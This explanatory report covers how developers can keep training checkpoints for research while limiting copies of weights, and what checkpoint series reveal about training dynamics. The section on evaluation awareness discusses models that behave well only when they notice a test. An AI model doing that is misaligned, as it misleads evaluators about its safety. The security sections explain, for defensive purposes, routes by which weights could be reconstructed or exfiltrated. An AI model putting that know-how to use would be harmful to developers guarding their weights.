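# Keeping Training Checkpoints for Research While Limiting Copies of Model Weights

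## Checkpoints, copies and read access

A language model is a computer program that predicts text by doing arithmetic on a very large collection of numbers, called its weights, which are set during training. Developers save the model's state from time to time during training, and each saved state is a checkpoint. Most checkpoints are saved so that training can resume after a crash, and they are out of date within hours. Researchers would still like developers to keep many of them, because a series of checkpoints lets them study how a model's abilities and internal structure change during training, a field called training dynamics. The people who protect frontier models (those that match or exceed the best in existence) from theft want few copies of the weights and few people able to read them. These goals conflict, but less than they seem to, because a developer can keep more checkpoints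 without making more copies of each one or letting more people read them.

### What a checkpoint contains

The research organization RAND (2024) uses "weights" to mean all the parameters, or numbers, that a model learns in training. A 12-billion-parameter model consists of 12 billion of these numbers and an architecture, the fixed plan for multiplying and adding them. The weights are worth stealing because they are the product of all the data, computing power and improvements in method that went into training. A thief who has them needs only the architecture and enough hardware to run the model, and can then use it without restrictions or monitoring.

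The weights are random at the start of training. Each training step feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly it predicted each next token (a word or piece of a word), and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained Pythia, a family of small open models, for about 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens each.

How far each weight moves depends on the optimizer, usually Adam or its variant AdamW. For every weight, the optimizer keeps a running average of recent gradients (the directions of change) and another of their squares. These averages are part of the optimizer state, which is needed to resume training properly but not to run the model. In *DataStates-LLM*, Maurya, Rafique and colleagues (2026) measured a 13-billion-parameter model with 25 GB of weights and 148 GB of optimizer state. Training commonly stores each working weight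 in 16 bits (2 bytes) and each of the optimizer's numbers in 32 bits (4 bytes). The optimizer state often also includes a master copy of the weights at this higher precision. Together, the two averages and the master copy take 12 bytes per weight, compared with 2 for the working weight, which is close to the measured ratio. Someone who guards the weight files but neglects the optimizer files may therefore leave a more precise copy of the weights unprotected.

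Language models are trained in stages, which the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, documents in unusual detail. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining, by far the longest stage, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of mostly general text. Midtraining followed on 100 billion tokens that favor mathematics, code and question answering, and then the model was trained on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to help it handle long documents. These stages produce a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a better assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers to practice problems. A stage checkpoint is the model's state at the end of any stage. An intermediate checkpoint is its state at any point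 before training ends, so the last state of pretraining is both.

### Saving checkpoints and keeping them

Developers save checkpoints because hardware fails, and a run can only restart from its last saved state. Large runs are interrupted often. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an operational account of a large training run, cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in the 54 days of pretraining for Llama 3 405B, about one every three hours. Developers save at different intervals. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes a system that saved about every five minutes, so that a crash erased only the last five minutes of progress. In the run that Lablup analyzed, which trained the 102-billion-parameter model Solar Open, developers saved about every two hours and 13 minutes for most of the period.

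For recovery, developers need only the latest sound checkpoint, and perhaps a few older ones in case the error jumps and they decide to roll the run back. They could overwrite the rest, but the operators of the Solar Open run evidently did not. Lablup detected 523 saves in 55 days, and a save took up about 1,295 GB across the cluster. If all the saves had been that size and stayed on disk, they would have filled about 677 TB. Storage in use grew by about 510 TB over the period, mainly from checkpoints. A run can therefore leave hundreds of saved states behind even if nobody planned a research archive.

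Researchers want checkpoints kept because a finished model doesn't show the order in which it gained its abilities during training. For example, *How2Everything* (2026), which tests models on writing instructions for everyday procedures, reports that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 0.09 at step 9,000, 10.43 at the end of pretraining, 22.29 after midtraining and 27.36 after post-training. Researchers could not tell from the final score alone that the short midtraining stage accounts for the largest share of the gain.

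The weights are enough for scoring a model, but some experiments also need the optimizer state because they resume training partway through. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) used a downloaded end-of-pretraining checkpoint of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, including its AdamW state, to run midtraining on the original data sequence with some of the text replaced.

### Three quantities

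A developer can increase any one of three numbers without increasing the others: the distinct checkpoints it keeps, the copies of each (a copy is one stored instance of a given checkpoint), and the people and programs with read access, who can obtain the weight values themselves and so copy them. People who discuss checkpoint security tend to confuse these numbers. For example, a laboratory might keep four checkpoints, with two copies of each, one in its main store and one in a backup, and give five people and programs read access.

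| Change from the starting position | Distinct checkpoints | Copies of each | People and programs with read access |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Keep 16 more states from the same run | 20 | 2 | 5 |
| Add a second backup under the same accounts | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Give three more researchers accounts that can read the files | 4 | 2 | 8 |

A count of files would obscure these differences. The laboratory holds 8 stored instances at the start, 40 after the second row and 12 after the third. The last row adds none, though it may well be the change that a security team likes least. File counts also mislead because training software splits a single checkpoint into pieces across many machines. Maurya and colleagues found the weights of their 13-billion-parameter model in 172 files, which together made one copy.

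In practice, checkpoints, copies and read access affect one another. Fault-tolerant systems deliberately store extra copies. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes a system that places checkpoints in a machine's own memory, in the memory of other machines and in remote storage, so one checkpoint may exist in three places before any researcher asks for it. Read access matters most because anyone who has it can make copies that no inventory lists. This is why the third level of RAND's scale of protection confines the weights to a few managed locations and denies direct read access even to authorized users, while the second level still allows untracked copies inside the developer's network.

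Millions of people can use a chatbot without having read access to its weights. Whether a program has read access depends on what it can return, and even a function that looks harmless can expose the weights. RAND gives the example of code that returns one weight when given its position. Run enough times, this code returns every weight, so a program that can do this effectively has read access, whatever its documentation calls it.

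### What counts as a copy

For security purposes, a file should count as a copy of a model if someone could use it, along with whatever else is freely available, to run a model about as capable as the original for far less than the cost of training one. Requiring a copy to match the original bit for bit would be too narrow, because a thief does not need identical bits. That stricter definition is useful for research, which often depends on the exact values. The two definitions give different results in several common cases.

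Compressing a model to 4 bits per weight leaves only 16 possible codes for each weight and shrinks a 12-billion-parameter model from 24 GB to about 6 GB. Such versions still perform decently, so RAND advises developers to assume 4-bit weights when they calculate how much data a thief would have to move. A 4-bit version is therefore a copy for security purposes, but it is a doubtful substitute for the original in research, because the change from one checkpoint to the next can be smaller than the rounding, and a series of 4-bit checkpoints could then hide what researchers want to study. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that much more heavily compressed weights could be restored to a working model far more cheaply than by training from scratch, so file size alone does not determine whether a file is a copy. Fragments are even harder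 to judge. RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities in some architectures. It doubts that 1 percent would be of much use, but warns that this judgment may change.

A fine-tuned variant is a model trained a little further for a particular purpose. All its weights may differ from the original's, so it counts as a new checkpoint with its own copies. It also contains nearly everything the original learned, so securing the base model protects very little if a customer-service variant is left on an ordinary server.

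An adapter is a small file of extra weights that modifies a base model whose own weights stay fixed. In the common low-rank form, the adapter corrects a 5,120 by 5,120 table of weights using two 5,120 by 16 tables, which together hold about 0.6 percent as many numbers. The adapter does nothing without the base model and doesn't contain a copy of its weights. But if the base model is public, the adapter is the only secret part, and anyone who takes it can reconstruct the whole modified model.

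The difference between two checkpoints, found by subtracting one set of weights from the other, behaves similarly. It doesn't reveal either checkpoint by itself, but anyone who has it and one of the checkpoints can compute the other. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to save space, keeping light "differential" checkpoints in memory and full base checkpoints in remote storage. Anyone who can read a base checkpoint and 153 differences can reconstruct all 154 checkpoints. Similarly, anyone who knows the random weights from the start of training can recover the finished model from the difference between the two. A developer might see no reason to guard those starting weights because they have no capabilities, and Biderman and colleagues published theirs with their other checkpoints.

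It is sometimes hard to say what counts as a checkpoint. *LayerCheck* (Sun, 2026) describes a method that saves a model's layers at different times and recovers the model by combining the latest saved version of each. Training can resume from this composite, but a study of training dynamics that treated it as the model's state at a single moment would date its layers wrongly.

The last category is recorded activations, the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes an input. Interpretability, the study of what a model computes, relies on them heavily. Nobody can run a model directly from a dataset of activations, but the dataset can be far larger than the model. The biggest Pythia model has 36 layers, each with an output of 5,120 numbers per token. Recording every layer's output at 16 bits takes about 370 KB per token, so the recording exceeds the size of the model after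 some 65,000 tokens, the length of a short novel. The recordings also contain information about the weights. Anyone who has a linear layer's outputs for enough different known inputs can use ordinary algebra to recover that layer's weights up to rounding. An unlimited right to record activations is therefore close to read access, although a modest sample of activations on chosen texts is not a copy of the model.

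### The storage arithmetic, and the conflict

A 16-bit weight takes 2 bytes, so a model with 12 billion parameters takes 24 GB and one with a trillion takes 2 TB. Biderman and colleagues kept 154 checkpoints of each model, which is a useful reference point for a large research archive. The last column below adds optimizer state at 12 bytes per weight, consistent with measurements by Maurya and colleagues. All figures are for one copy of each checkpoint.

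| Parameters | One checkpoint, weights only | 154 checkpoints, weights only | 154 checkpoints with optimizer state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 24 GB | 3.7 TB | 26 TB |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 308 TB | 2,160 TB |

The archive for the smaller model fits on a few hard disks. The larger model's archive needs a data center, but its 308 TB is less than the 510 TB by which storage grew during the training run for Solar Open, a model about a tenth of the size. The archive becomes burdensome only with optimizer state, because 2,160 TB would nearly fill the Solar Open cluster's total storage of about 2,250 TB. Compression can reduce this, and *BitSnap* (2025) reports shrinking model states by a factor of 16 and optimizer states by half. A developer able to train a trillion-parameter model can surely pay for the disks.

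More disk space does not protect model weights, and compression does not reduce the number of checkpoints, copies or people with read access. Current research on training dynamics increases all three. The Allen Institute released OLMo 2 with "thousands of intermediate checkpoints", according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), and everyone who downloads one creates a new copy and gains read access to it. This does no harm with a public model, because its weights are not secret. With a frontier model whose developer keeps the weights private, each download would create another place to steal them from, and RAND points out that a less secure extra copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security.

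There are three ways to ease the conflict. Developers can keep fewer checkpoints, hoping that a few well-chosen ones show most of what a long series would. Researchers can study small open models instead of frontier models, which works if the findings also hold for models a hundred times larger. Or developers can let researchers run experiments on the weights through what RAND calls a permitted interface, an approved way of using them that makes copying hard. Developers could then keep more checkpoints without adding copies or expanding read access.

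## What a sequence of pretraining checkpoints shows

A series of checkpoints can show the order in which a model gained its abilities and what changed inside it when an ability appeared. If the training data are known, the series can also show what text the model had been trained on by then. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that most interpretability research still studies finished models. Some researchers study earlier checkpoints to explain how mechanisms form, change or vanish. Others use them to understand the finished model. For example, if two explanations of a behavior predict different orders of events during training, the checkpoints can help decide between them.

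### Pythia and its data order

Much of this work began in 2023 with Pythia. Biderman and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, once on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and once on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. They saved 154 checkpoints of each of the 16 models, at step 0, at every power of two from step 1 to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps until the end of training. By their count, earlier public suites offered far fewer checkpoints per model, as few as 30 in GPT-Neo and eight in BLOOM.

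Every Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, with the same text in the same order across model sizes. The team also published a tool that reconstructs the exact batch of text for any training step, so a researcher can list everything a model had been trained on by any checkpoint.

Knowing the order of the training data lets researchers ask causal questions, such as whether a certain kind of text makes a model biased. With Pythia, a researcher can load a checkpoint and its optimizer state, resume training on the original sequence with only that text changed, and compare the result with the original model. Both runs start from the same weights and see otherwise identical data, so the change very probably caused any clear difference. Comparing two models trained on different collections would settle little, because the collections differ in many ways, and even the order of the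 same text may affect bias. Checkpoints without the data also support much weaker conclusions. If an ability appears between steps 5,000 and 6,000, anything the model read up to that point could have contributed, and researchers can't tell from the weights which text mattered.

Biderman and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on gender bias. They took models of four sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and retrained them from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens (7 percent of training) before the end, using the same text with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. They also tried a longer intervention of 63 billion tokens on the 1.4-billion-parameter model. On WinoBias, which tests whether a model matches pronouns to occupations by stereotype, all the retrained models gave fewer stereotyped answers than the originals, and the largest went from favoring the stereotypes to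 favoring their opposites. The models lost little of their general ability to predict text. Scores on a second test, CrowS-Pairs, also improved, but they varied so much during training that the team could not tell whether the bias or the test was unstable, a problem the final score alone would not have revealed.

The team's memorization study used the data order to test whether models memorize more of what they read late in training. Several of the researchers expected this, because a model has had less time to absorb that text into its general picture of language. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of every training sequence and counted the passage as memorized if the model produced the next 32 exactly. In the 12-billion-parameter model, memorized passages occurred at an even rate throughout training and closely fitted a Poisson process, the statistical pattern of independent events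 that occur at a constant average rate. A developer therefore cannot prevent memorization of sensitive text by scheduling it early or late. The team still suggests scheduling it early, so that the developer is more likely to notice memorization before the run ends.

### When abilities appear

Biderman and colleagues' remaining case study required the series of checkpoints. Earlier work had found that models do better at arithmetic with numbers that occur often in their training text, and the team wanted to know when this dependence begins. They gave the models addition and multiplication problems and, for each checkpoint they tested, counted how often the first number had occurred in the text up to that step. They also asked trivia questions and counted how often the people and things in each question and answer had occurred together. In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, accuracy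 began to correlate with frequency after about step 65,000, about 45 percent of the way through training. In multiplication, the accuracy gap between the most common and least common tenth of numbers kept widening. Smaller models mostly lacked the correlation, but they also got most of the answers wrong, which left little room for accuracy to vary with frequency. The apparent size threshold may therefore reflect how hard the tasks are.

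A series of checkpoints can also show the order in which abilities arrive. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examines how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt, using six checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and five of the 7-billion-parameter one. Both models could copy a label that occurred twice in the prompt at the first checkpoint tested, after 21 billion and 42 billion tokens respectively. The ability to withhold a label when none repeated came next. The smaller model gave a label on 60 to 73 percent of such prompts at its first three checkpoints and on 3 to 17 percent at its last three, so the change happened between 315 billion and 839 billion tokens. The ability to retrieve the label for the right class came last. The larger model could do this by 630 billion tokens, with an accuracy of 0.67, but the smaller one never did.

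A series of checkpoints can also fail to show when abilities develop. Copying was already present at the first checkpoint, as was the larger model's ability to withhold labels, so these results don't show when either began. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model performed at chance at all six of its checkpoints, which revealed nothing about the order in which the abilities develop.

*Logic Before Language* (2026) summarizes earlier studies as finding that models acquire abilities in a broadly consistent order across random seeds, model families and mixtures of training data. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) examines whether different models share such an order by comparing nine models from the Pythia, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and LLM360 projects, chosen partly because their developers had released fairly dense checkpoints. Such comparisons can cover only models whose developers published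 intermediate checkpoints, which excludes most of the models people use.

Researchers also want to know what changes inside a model when an ability appears. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits at every checkpoint of Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. A circuit is a small part of a model that accounts for its behavior on a particular task. They chose four simple tasks:

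- In a sentence where John and Mary go to a store and John gives someone a drink, name Mary as the recipient.
- Choose the pronoun that conventionally goes with a person's name.
- Given the year a war began, complete the year it ended with a later one.
- Choose "are" over "is" after a plural subject, even if a singular noun comes between them.

To find a circuit, they treated the model as a network of connected components. The components are attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and blocks that process each position separately. For each prompt, they wrote an altered version that called for a different answer, for example by making Mary the giver. They then used gradients to estimate how much the model's performance would fall if a given connection carried the signal from the altered prompt. Starting with the connections with the largest estimated effects,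 they searched for the smallest set that preserved at least 80 percent of the model's performance while all the others carried the signal from the altered prompt.

Certain types of attention head appeared at about the same time as the abilities. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. They emerged in most models soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and the ability to complete the year followed immediately. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name into the answer, emerged between 2 billion and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on the drink sentence. The timing alone is weak evidence that the heads produced the abilities, but these heads also contribute most to the finished circuits. The token counts are approximate because Pythia's checkpoints are spaced 2 billion tokens apart after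 the first 2 billion, which is about step 1,000.

### Changes behind a steady score

After a model has learned a task, the components that perform it may change while its score barely moves. In the 160-million-parameter model, Tigges and colleagues found a head that began working as a name-mover head after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Successor heads raise the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as Friday after Thursday. The model's main successor head lost this function near the end of training, just as a head six layers later became better at it, and performance held steady throughout.

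The method of solving the task stayed the same through these changes. For the drink sentence, some heads detect that John's name occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from John, and the name-movers copy the remaining name. Tigges and colleagues worked out this sequence from the finished model, then measured how much of the behavior depended on each step at earlier checkpoints. The share was generally above 50 percent and did not change dramatically once the circuit had formed. A researcher with only the final weights would therefore have described the method correctly for most of training, and would have been wrong only if they assumed that the same heads had always carried it out. The authors caution that the method might also change on harder tasks, which may allow several methods.

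Attention heads are fairly coarse units, and many researchers now prefer to track features. A model's activation at one layer, for one token, is a list of perhaps 2,048 numbers. A program called a sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, so that it can rebuild each list by adding up a few of them. Ideally, a feature corresponds to something recognizable, like plural nouns. But if researchers train a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint, they get separate dictionaries and have to guess which entries match.

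A crosscoder solves this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. For a piece of text *x*, it computes a single list of feature strengths *f*(*x*) from the activations of all the checkpoints, and rebuilds the activation at checkpoint *t* as

*a*ₜ(*x*) ≈ *W*ₜ *f*(*x*) + *b*ₜ

where each column of *W*ₜ is the direction of one feature at that checkpoint and *b*ₜ is a constant. Training penalizes strong features with long columns, so a feature's column shrinks toward zero at any checkpoint where the feature is of no use. Its length over time therefore shows when the feature appears and fades.

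Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to study how models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, accuracy rose from about 50 percent (chance) to above 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then stayed level. The researchers trained a crosscoder on the model's checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the right answer at each checkpoint, and expressed each contribution as a share of the feature's total across the three.

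| What the feature detects | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Early in training the model relied on detectors for particular fragments and words, and later it relied more on grammatical categories. Much of the change came after accuracy had leveled off. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features for separate languages partly merged into shared ones, also while accuracy barely changed. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages. The evidence is imperfect because people labeled the features by reading the text that activated them most, and the features' contributions were approximated from gradients. But Bayazit and colleagues also found the shift from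 words to categories in the OLMo model, and it would be surprising if errors of this kind had produced the same shift there.

Even the training loss, the error that training reduces, can hide large changes. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, asked how many directions a model's activations occupy. They fed the model about 10,000 pieces of text, recorded the last layer's activation at the final token of each, and calculated how much these activations vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the total variation along direction *i*, their main measure, called RankMe, is

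RankMe = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

This is effectively a count of the directions in use. If the variation is spread evenly over four directions, RankMe is 4. If one direction accounts for 97 percent of the variation and three others for 1 percent each, RankMe is about 1.2.

Li and colleagues found that the loss fell almost steadily during training, while this count of directions in the activations fell, rose and fell again. The pattern appeared in OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. In the short "warmup" phase, the activations collapsed onto a few directions and the model produced repetitive text. In the "entropy-seeking" phase, the count grew two- or threefold, and the model's predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in its training data, most closely near the end of the phase. In the "compression-seeking"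 phase, the variation concentrated again, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose sharply. The larger OLMo 2 model, which trained on far more text than Pythia, later went through further expansion and contraction, so the number of phases is probably not fixed.

It is less clear whether the contraction helps the model learn facts or merely happens at the same time. Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a very simple model. The final contraction disappeared when they made all tokens equally common, or when they gave the model at least as many dimensions as it had tokens to tell apart. In the simple model, common tokens separate first, and rare ones later have to share the directions already in use. This may explain the geometry, but it doesn't show that the geometry produces the gain on TriviaQA, and Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

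They also followed an 8-billion-parameter model through post-training. The count rose during supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, then fell during reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more mathematics problems than before when it had 16 tries at each, but fewer when it had 256, which suggests that its answers had become less varied.

### How the measure affects the date

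When a model "learns" something depends partly on what researchers measure. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), Ge, Shu and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features were already present in the random starting weights and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. At about the same point, the directions of most features turned nearly at right angles to their earlier directions, then rotated only slowly.

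More complex features tended to appear later in training, but the correlation was modest, at 0.31 across 100 features that a language model had rated for complexity. Complexity therefore accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in timing. The order was clearer for specific types of feature. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

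That last range is much later than the point at which Tigges and colleagues found induction heads, which was soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000. Both results could be right, because one study scored the behavior of attention heads and the other tracked individual features in a single layer. A head could learn the general copying pattern early and support more specific features later, although neither study tested this. Someone who wanted one date for the arrival of induction would have to choose between two that differ by a factor of ten or more.

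A more serious difficulty affects any date that comes from a model's outputs. A model's last step is to multiply its final activation by a large table of weights, the readout, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. If the activation is *h* and a token's row is *w*, the token's score is *h* · *w*. Between two checkpoints both can change, and the score changes by

Δ*h* · *w* + *h* · Δ*w* + Δ*h* · Δ*w*

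The score alone therefore doesn't reveal whether the model's internal representation improved or the readout became better at expressing what was already there.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, separated the information in a model's activations from the model's use of it by training a probe, a simple classifier that recovers information from activations. By step 512 in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the probe could tell almost perfectly whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, while the model's own choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. They also combined the activations from one checkpoint with the readout from another. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the readout from step 1,000 predicted the next token from step-256 activations better than the step-256 readout did. A similar swap with the readout from the end of training raised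 agreement accuracy at step 1,000 from 0.80 to 0.925, but this gain disappeared when they first rotated the final readout to line up with the early one, which makes the swaps weaker evidence than the probe.

To test whether the readout's learning speed matters, the researchers trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. When it learned faster, its features developed earlier and the gap between probe and output closed sooner, but the final losses were nearly the same. Each setting had only one run. The effect may also be weaker in larger models, because the readout made up about 42 percent of these models but about 10 percent of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia.

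In Pythia, the readout reorganizes most between steps 512 and 1,600, when many of the abilities in these studies seem to appear. The jump in agreement accuracy that Bayazit and colleagues used to choose their checkpoints spans this period. The work of Tigges and colleagues also has this ambiguity, according to He and colleagues, because it scored some attention heads through the readout. Dates from the first 1 or 2 percent of training are therefore less reliable than later ones, because outputs largely catch up with activations once the readout has settled.

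The readout can also change late in training, at least in small models. In *The Garden of Forking Paths*, Nicolini, Staiano and colleagues (2024) plotted the readout's weights in Pythia models and found that they split into two groups, at about step 80,000 in the 70-million-parameter model and step 105,000 in the 160-million-parameter one. They propose that developers could save energy by stopping training once the split appears. Doing so with a large model would be risky on this evidence, because a stable pattern in one layer doesn't show that the rest of the model has stopped learning.

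### What the final weights could have shown

Researchers sometimes speak as though all such work depended on a long series of checkpoints. Several of the findings needed much less.

| Finding | What the final weights could show | What else the finding needed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized text is spread evenly over training | Which passages the model memorized | The data order |
| Changing pronouns late in training reduces bias | The original model's bias | One earlier checkpoint with optimizer state, and the data order |
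| Accuracy tracks frequency after about step 65,000 | The correlation at the end | A series, and the data order |
| Heads swap roles while the method stays the same | The method, and the heads that carry it out at the end | A series |
| Activations spread out and then contract | One value of RankMe | A series |
| Features change after accuracy levels off | The features in use at the end | At least one earlier checkpoint from after accuracy leveled off |
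| The readout lags behind the activations | Almost nothing, since the lag has largely closed | Early checkpoints |

Researchers can learn a lot about how a model works from its final weights, but little about how it came to work that way. A researcher with a practical question about a finished model, such as which components produce a harmful answer, may not need earlier checkpoints. The case for keeping a series of checkpoints is strongest for questions about when a model changed during training, or about changes that later training erased.

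Even then, a developer has to measure the model at many points but doesn't necessarily have to keep the weights. It could calculate accuracy and RankMe whenever it saved a checkpoint, record the numbers, delete the checkpoint and still have the same curves. This would work well for measurements that researchers had thought of beforehand, but not for later methods such as crosscoders, which appeared in 2024, after Pythia was finished. Ge, Bayazit and their colleagues could study Pythia's features only because the old checkpoints still existed. The readout swaps of 2026 also depended on saved checkpoints, as does any experiment that resumes training from an earlier state. If the developer had preserved the data order and every setting, it could recreate missing checkpoints by retraining the model, but this would be prohibitively expensive for a frontier model.

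The choice of which checkpoints to keep can also change a conclusion. When He and colleagues fitted their dictionary of readout features to 32 checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, 24 percent of the features peaked early and then decayed. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02 percent.

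## Evaluating a model at several points in its own training

Developers also have questions about their own particular models that the general science of training can't answer. If a finished model deceives its users, its developer needs to know which training stage is responsible. If the model is still in training, the developer needs to know whether a dangerous ability is growing. Pythia's checkpoints can't answer either question, since another model may have developed differently, so the developer has to test its own model at several points in its training.

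### Comparing stages with OLMo 3

The simplest way to trace a behavior is to run the same test after every stage and subtract. If *y*ₖ is the score after stage *k*, the change during that stage is

*y*ₖ − *y*ₖ₋₁

Anyone who tests only the first and last models measures the sum of these changes, which may be small because two large changes canceled out.

Outsiders can make this comparison only if the developer publishes the model at the end of each stage. Many developers publish only the finished model. Even Qwen 3 32B, a strong model with public weights, has no public base version, as Ettinger and colleagues point out. They released the checkpoints from every stage of OLMo 3, along with the training text, code and logs. The OLMo 3 models have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models.

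They also trained several models from the same base. The Think models reason at length before they answer and the Instruct models answer directly, but both go through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models skip the first two stages, so neither can have caused a behavior that develops during an RL-Zero model's training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed the RL-Zero model for code through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning. The model's accuracy at recalling information from the prompt fell from 0.59 to 0.51, so reinforcement learning can apparently weaken this ability on its own.

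Subtracting scores between consecutive stages shows which stage changed a behavior, but not which part of the stage changed it. Stages differ in text, training method and length, so if a score rises during preference tuning, the cause may be the method or the particular examples. Ettinger and colleagues also ran each post-training stage several times with different settings and merged two parallel midtraining runs to make the 32-billion-parameter model, so the published sequence is not quite the record of a single run.

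### Which stage introduced a behavior

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, worries evaluators because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test will look safer than it is. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for the origin of this awareness in OLMo 3, using the base model and the checkpoints after each of the Think models' three post-training stages.

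They measured what the model represented internally and what it wrote. For the internal measure, they used 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt was addressed to a model "talking to a real user" and the other to a model "talking to an AI evaluator". They averaged the difference in activations between the two to get a direction, and checked how well a prompt's position along it separated real user conversations from questions in an honesty test. For the written measure, they collected 3,000 answers to the honesty test from each checkpoint, and another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each answer showed awareness of being tested.

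| Stage | 7 billion parameters: answers with any sign of awareness | 32 billion parameters: answers with any sign of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After preference tuning | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The base models already separated the two kinds of prompt to some extent, and supervised fine-tuning improved the separation. After that, the direction hardly changed. Its cosine similarity between any two later checkpoints was at least 0.998, where 1 means identical, but only 0.72 between the smaller base model and its later versions. The written remarks also became more common during supervised fine-tuning. In the larger model they became more common again during reinforcement learning, which one would not have predicted from the stable internal direction. Most of the answers counted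 in the table showed only weak or ambiguous signs. The internal measure is also a poor guide to individual answers, because it barely correlated with the judge's scores across prompts.

Other researchers have traced quite different behaviors to supervised fine-tuning. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested seven families of models, including OLMo 3, at three stages of training. At each stage, copies of a model played cooperation games against one another for 200 rounds. When the players could see the last 40 rounds instead of the last two, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 after later training. Most of the increase in this effect had therefore appeared before the models were optimized for preferences or rewards.

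Researchers can't tell which stage of training produced a behavior if it is already present in their earliest checkpoint. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) examines how OLMo 3 judges the reliability of sources. The model's score for telling coherent descriptions of research methods from incoherent ones rose from 0.44 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.61 after the last round of reinforcement learning, with a dip after preference tuning. Its score for detecting fabricated statistics never exceeded 0.06. Later training evidently didn't create this weakness, which could have come from supervised fine-tuning or from the base model.

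### Looking inside a stage

Once researchers know the stage at which a change happened, they can use the checkpoints on either side of it to study the change. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Simple classifiers could extract the answer from the models' activations, but the models' own answers were poor, and post-training made them worse on average. In the two models with published stage checkpoints, the decline happened during supervised fine-tuning. Laubrock then combined the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another and traced the decline to weights in the early layers, even though it affected how the models used information rather than whether they had it.

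In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied whether chat models reply in the user's own variety of English. They used a ratio that is 1 if the replies differ between varieties as much as the requests do, and 0 if the replies don't differ at all. For British spelling, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 0.171 as a base model, 0.120 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.058 after preference tuning. Preference tuning caused slightly more than half of the total drop, so supervised fine-tuning isn't always the main cause.

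They also measured directly which replies each stage favored, using

*r* = (1/|*y*|) × [log *π*ₖ(*y* | *x*) − log *π*ₖ₋₁(*y* | *x*)]

where *π*ₖ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives reply *y* to request *x* after stage *k*, and |*y*| is the length of the reply in tokens. If *r* is positive, the stage made that reply more likely. After preference tuning, the models answered nearly everyone in more standard English. But once Kou and colleagues had adjusted for how likely each reply was beforehand, they found that preference tuning still favored matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish, in all ten families of models they tested. The uniform replies had concealed this.

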